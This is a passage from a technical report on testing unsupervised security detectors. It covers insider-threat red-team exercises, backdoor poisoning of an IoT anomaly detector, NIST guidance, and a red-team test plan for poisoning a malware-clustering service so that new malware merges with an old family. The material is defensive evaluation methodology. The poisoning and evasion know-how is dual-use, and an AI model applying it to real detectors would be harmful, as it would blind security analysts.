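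An independent red team, led by the security group CERT, based its scenarios on case studies of real insiders. It chose employees whose ordinary work fitted each scenario and added the malicious actions to their records. In the main scenario, three colleagues used messages and email to plan the theft of company secrets and start a rival business. The planted activity made up about 0.08% of user-days, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day. The research team received the answers only after it had produced its results.

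The researchers ran 484 experiments on two months of data. They highlighted an AUROC of 0.979, from a method that generates fake records by drawing each feature independently and then trains a classifier to tell real records from fakes. But AUROC was a poor guide to which detector would help an analyst. The table compares the fake-record method with a detector designed to catch an "ambitious leader" who recruits others to steal secrets. It shows how many of September's 98 planted user-days were among each detector's highest-ranked results.

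| Detector | AUROC | Top 50 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 | Top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records against fakes | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 72 |
| Ambitious leader | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 46 | 48 |

An analyst with time to check 500 user-days would have found 43 planted ones with the second detector and 3 with the first. Another method had an AUROC of 0.301, worse than guessing, but put five planted targets among its top 100 results. An exercise with planted targets should therefore report how many of them appear within the number of alerts that staff can check.

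The ambitious-leader detector did well partly because the red team happened to plant something close to what it was designed to detect. A detector of suspicious web use scored 0.477 and 0.507 in the two months, about the same as guessing, because the planted thieves rarely used the web. Senator and colleagues conclude that the measurements are only as informative as the planted targets, and that testers must repeat the exercise with different ones. Young, Memory and colleagues did this in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, using eight months of real data and scenarios that the system's developers had neither seen nor thought of. They report that a combination of unsupervised detectors found a large variety of these scenarios.

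Small numbers limit such exercises too. October's data contained six planted users. Even if a detector found all six, its true detection rate for users like them could be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. Senator and colleagues also counted all the original activity as legitimate. That is reasonable when real insiders are so rare, but if one of the 5,500 people was stealing secrets, catching them counted as a false alarm.

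The red team in this exercise imitated past insiders. It didn't study the detectors and try to evade or poison them, so the results measure how well the system finds realistic misconduct but give little evidence of how well it resists an attack adapted to it. To test that resistance, a tester can plant the same anomalies before and after poisoning the training data. If the detector finds 40 of 50 plants before the poisoning and 15 after, the poison is the likely cause, unless retraining on ordinary new data produces a similar drop.

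### Labels hidden in unlabelled tests

Much of the published evidence on unsupervised systems depends on labels. The experiments on neural clustering mostly measured damage as a loss of accuracy against known classes. This is convenient in a laboratory, but the classes may not be the grouping the operator wanted. Suppose an operator wants four photographs sorted by place. Two show a cat and a dog on a lawn, one animal in each, and the other two show a cat and a dog on a sofa. The system sorts them correctly until an attack makes it sort them by animal. Accuracy against the animal labels then rises from 50% to 100%, although the attack has ruined the grouping for the operator.

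Researchers can also end up using labels when they choose settings. Senator and colleagues tried several ways of normalising their data and found that ranking each day against the same person's other days worked best. They could know this only from the answer keys, and an operator without them would have had to guess. For the real-against-fake method, this ranking gave the highest AUROC in both months, which is some reassurance.

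In other papers, the "anomaly detector" is a supervised classifier. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (Salish and Kuniyilh, June 2026) describes a backdoor in a model that detects anomalies in connected devices and keeps learning as new data arrive. The model is a neural network that learns from a public dataset of labelled traffic, with eight kinds of attack grouped into a single anomalous class and the rest labelled benign. The only component that learns without labels is an autoencoder, which the attacker uses to make the triggers.

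The attack puts a trigger on traffic labeled "normal" so that the network learns to connect the trigger with that label. The result may not extend to a detector that trains only on normal traffic. Such a detector has no second class, so an attacker would have to make the trigger lower an anomaly score instead. This experiment can't show whether that would be easier or harder.

The paper also lacks controls that would make its results easier to interpret. With 20% of the normal training data poisoned, the F1 score on triggered attacks was about 0.7, but Salish and Kuniyilh give no score for an unpoisoned model on the same inputs. Some of the loss may come from the trigger disturbing the input rather than the poisoning. On clean data, F1 was 0.94 without poison, 0.87 with 5% and 0.93 with 20% (0.91 in the text), so 5% poisoning apparently did more harm than 20%. Ordinary variation between training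 runs could explain this pattern, and repeated runs would have shown whether it does.

A reader can usually tell whether a model that a paper calls unsupervised is actually a classifier by checking the training loss. If the loss compares the model's output with class labels, the model is supervised. An F1 score alone doesn't show that a model is supervised, because researchers often use labels to evaluate unsupervised detectors after training.

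### What official guidance offers

NIST listed unsupervised learning among the methods covered when it announced its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but the coverage is thin. The taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines unsupervised learning in half a sentence and briefly mentions several of the attacks on malware clustering, centre-based detectors and PCA.

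The taxonomy's advice on noticing an attack doesn't suit these systems well. According to the taxonomy, availability poisoning, which makes a model worse on inputs in general, usually shows up in standard measures such as precision, recall and F1, all of which require correct answers. The taxonomy also classes poisoning of centre-based anomaly detectors as availability poisoning, although Kloft and Laskov's attacker wants the detector to accept one particular input. Even an operator who had labels for every other input might see no change in these measures.

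One defence in the taxonomy was designed for unlabelled data. Cretu and colleagues trained several anomaly detectors on different parts of a collection of network packets and had them vote on which packets to remove. This should work if the poison is confined to a few parts, but an attacker who adds a little to every part could influence most of the detectors.

The more useful general advice from Vassilev and colleagues is that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it. They complain that papers in the field are routinely impossible to compare because their assumptions and methods differ. They expect testing before deployment to prevent many attacks and make others harder, but warn that organisations may need further safeguards when the stakes are high.

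### A test plan for a malware-clustering service

Suppose a security company clusters 1,000 new malware files each week. It uses single linkage and, among the cuts that give 2 to 25 clusters, picks the one with the lowest Davies-Bouldin index, as Biggio and colleagues did in their malware experiment. Analysts then write one network signature per cluster. The company asks a red team whether an outsider could disrupt this process.

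The team imitates a criminal group that is about to release new malware and wants analysts to mistake it for an old family. The group knows the algorithm and the features but has never seen the company's collection, so it gathers a surrogate collection with its own honeypot. It can submit 10, 20 or 50 files a week (1%, 2% or 5% of the total), but it can't change or delete anyone else's files, and it gets no feedback.

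**A family with a known answer.** The team writes a harmless program that produces distinctive network traffic and makes 30 variants of it. It adds 20 to the week's files and keeps 10 back. Nobody has to label these files, because the team knows they belong together. Like the planted insiders, they let the team measure errors as well as changes.

Before the first run, the team defines success and names an old family as the target. The attack succeeds if most of the 20 variants end up in the same cluster as most of that family, while the rest of the collection stays about as stable as usual. To check the second condition, the team calculates the ARI between the groupings of the other original files with and without the attacker's files. The ARI must be higher than in the worst 5% of runs with ordinary new files.

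The team runs the test on an isolated copy of the service with 20 past weeks of data, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual week. Every run includes the 20 variants, and the service chooses its cut again each time, because added files can change which cut has the lowest index.

| Run | Files added to the week's collection | Runs per week of data |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | None | 5 |
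| Ordinary arrivals | Other real malware from the same week | 5 for each budget |
| Untargeted changes | Copies of real malware with random extra actions | 5 for each budget |
| Outsider's attack | Bridges built from the honeypot collection | 1 for each budget |
| Informed attack | Bridges built from the company's own data | 1 for each budget |

Reordering should change nothing under single linkage, except perhaps where distances tie, so any other difference suggests a software bug. The two middle controls give 100 runs each at every budget. If the outsider's attack fails but the informed attack works, the company is relying on the secrecy of its collection, and a leak would remove that protection.

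The people who build the outsider's files must not see the company's data or the results of earlier runs, or they will unintentionally tune the attack to the real collection. If the team lets them submit several versions and keeps the best, it must give the controls the same number of tries. The builders must also produce working files and run them in the company's sandbox, since a list of features that no program can have would prove little.

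**When to stop.** The team starts with 10 files and completes all 20 weeks before deciding whether to use more. If the outsider succeeds in fewer than half of the weeks, the team moves up to 20 files and then, if needed, to 50. It stops at 50 files or after 15 working days, whichever comes first. Without such a rule, a team could keep trying until something worked once and report only that success. The team also stops immediately if a test file leaves the isolated copy, because security companies share samples and the poison could spread to other collections.

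A run of failed attacks needs to be reported carefully. If the attack fails in all 20 weeks, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, which is a good chance for someone who can try every week.

Analysts write signatures from two sets of clusters, one made with the attacker's files and one without, and aren't told which is which. The team then runs the 10 variants it kept back and counts how many each set of signatures catches. This step may change the verdict, because two families could merge without doing any harm if the analysts notice two kinds of traffic and write a signature for each.

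Suppose the outsider's attack fails in most weeks with 10 files but works in 12 of 20 weeks with 20 files, while ordinary arrivals meet the same definition of success in 1 of 100 runs. The report should give both of these success rates, along with the range of rates consistent with 12 successes in 20 weeks, about 36% to 81%. It should also give the number of the 10 held-back variants that the signatures missed, with and without the attack. It should include every failed run, the measures the team chose in advance and any it added later, the hours spent building the attack, and identifiers for every test file so that the company can delete the files. Finally, it should list the attackers that the team did not imitate, such as one who adds a few files each week for a year or one who learns from the company's published family names.
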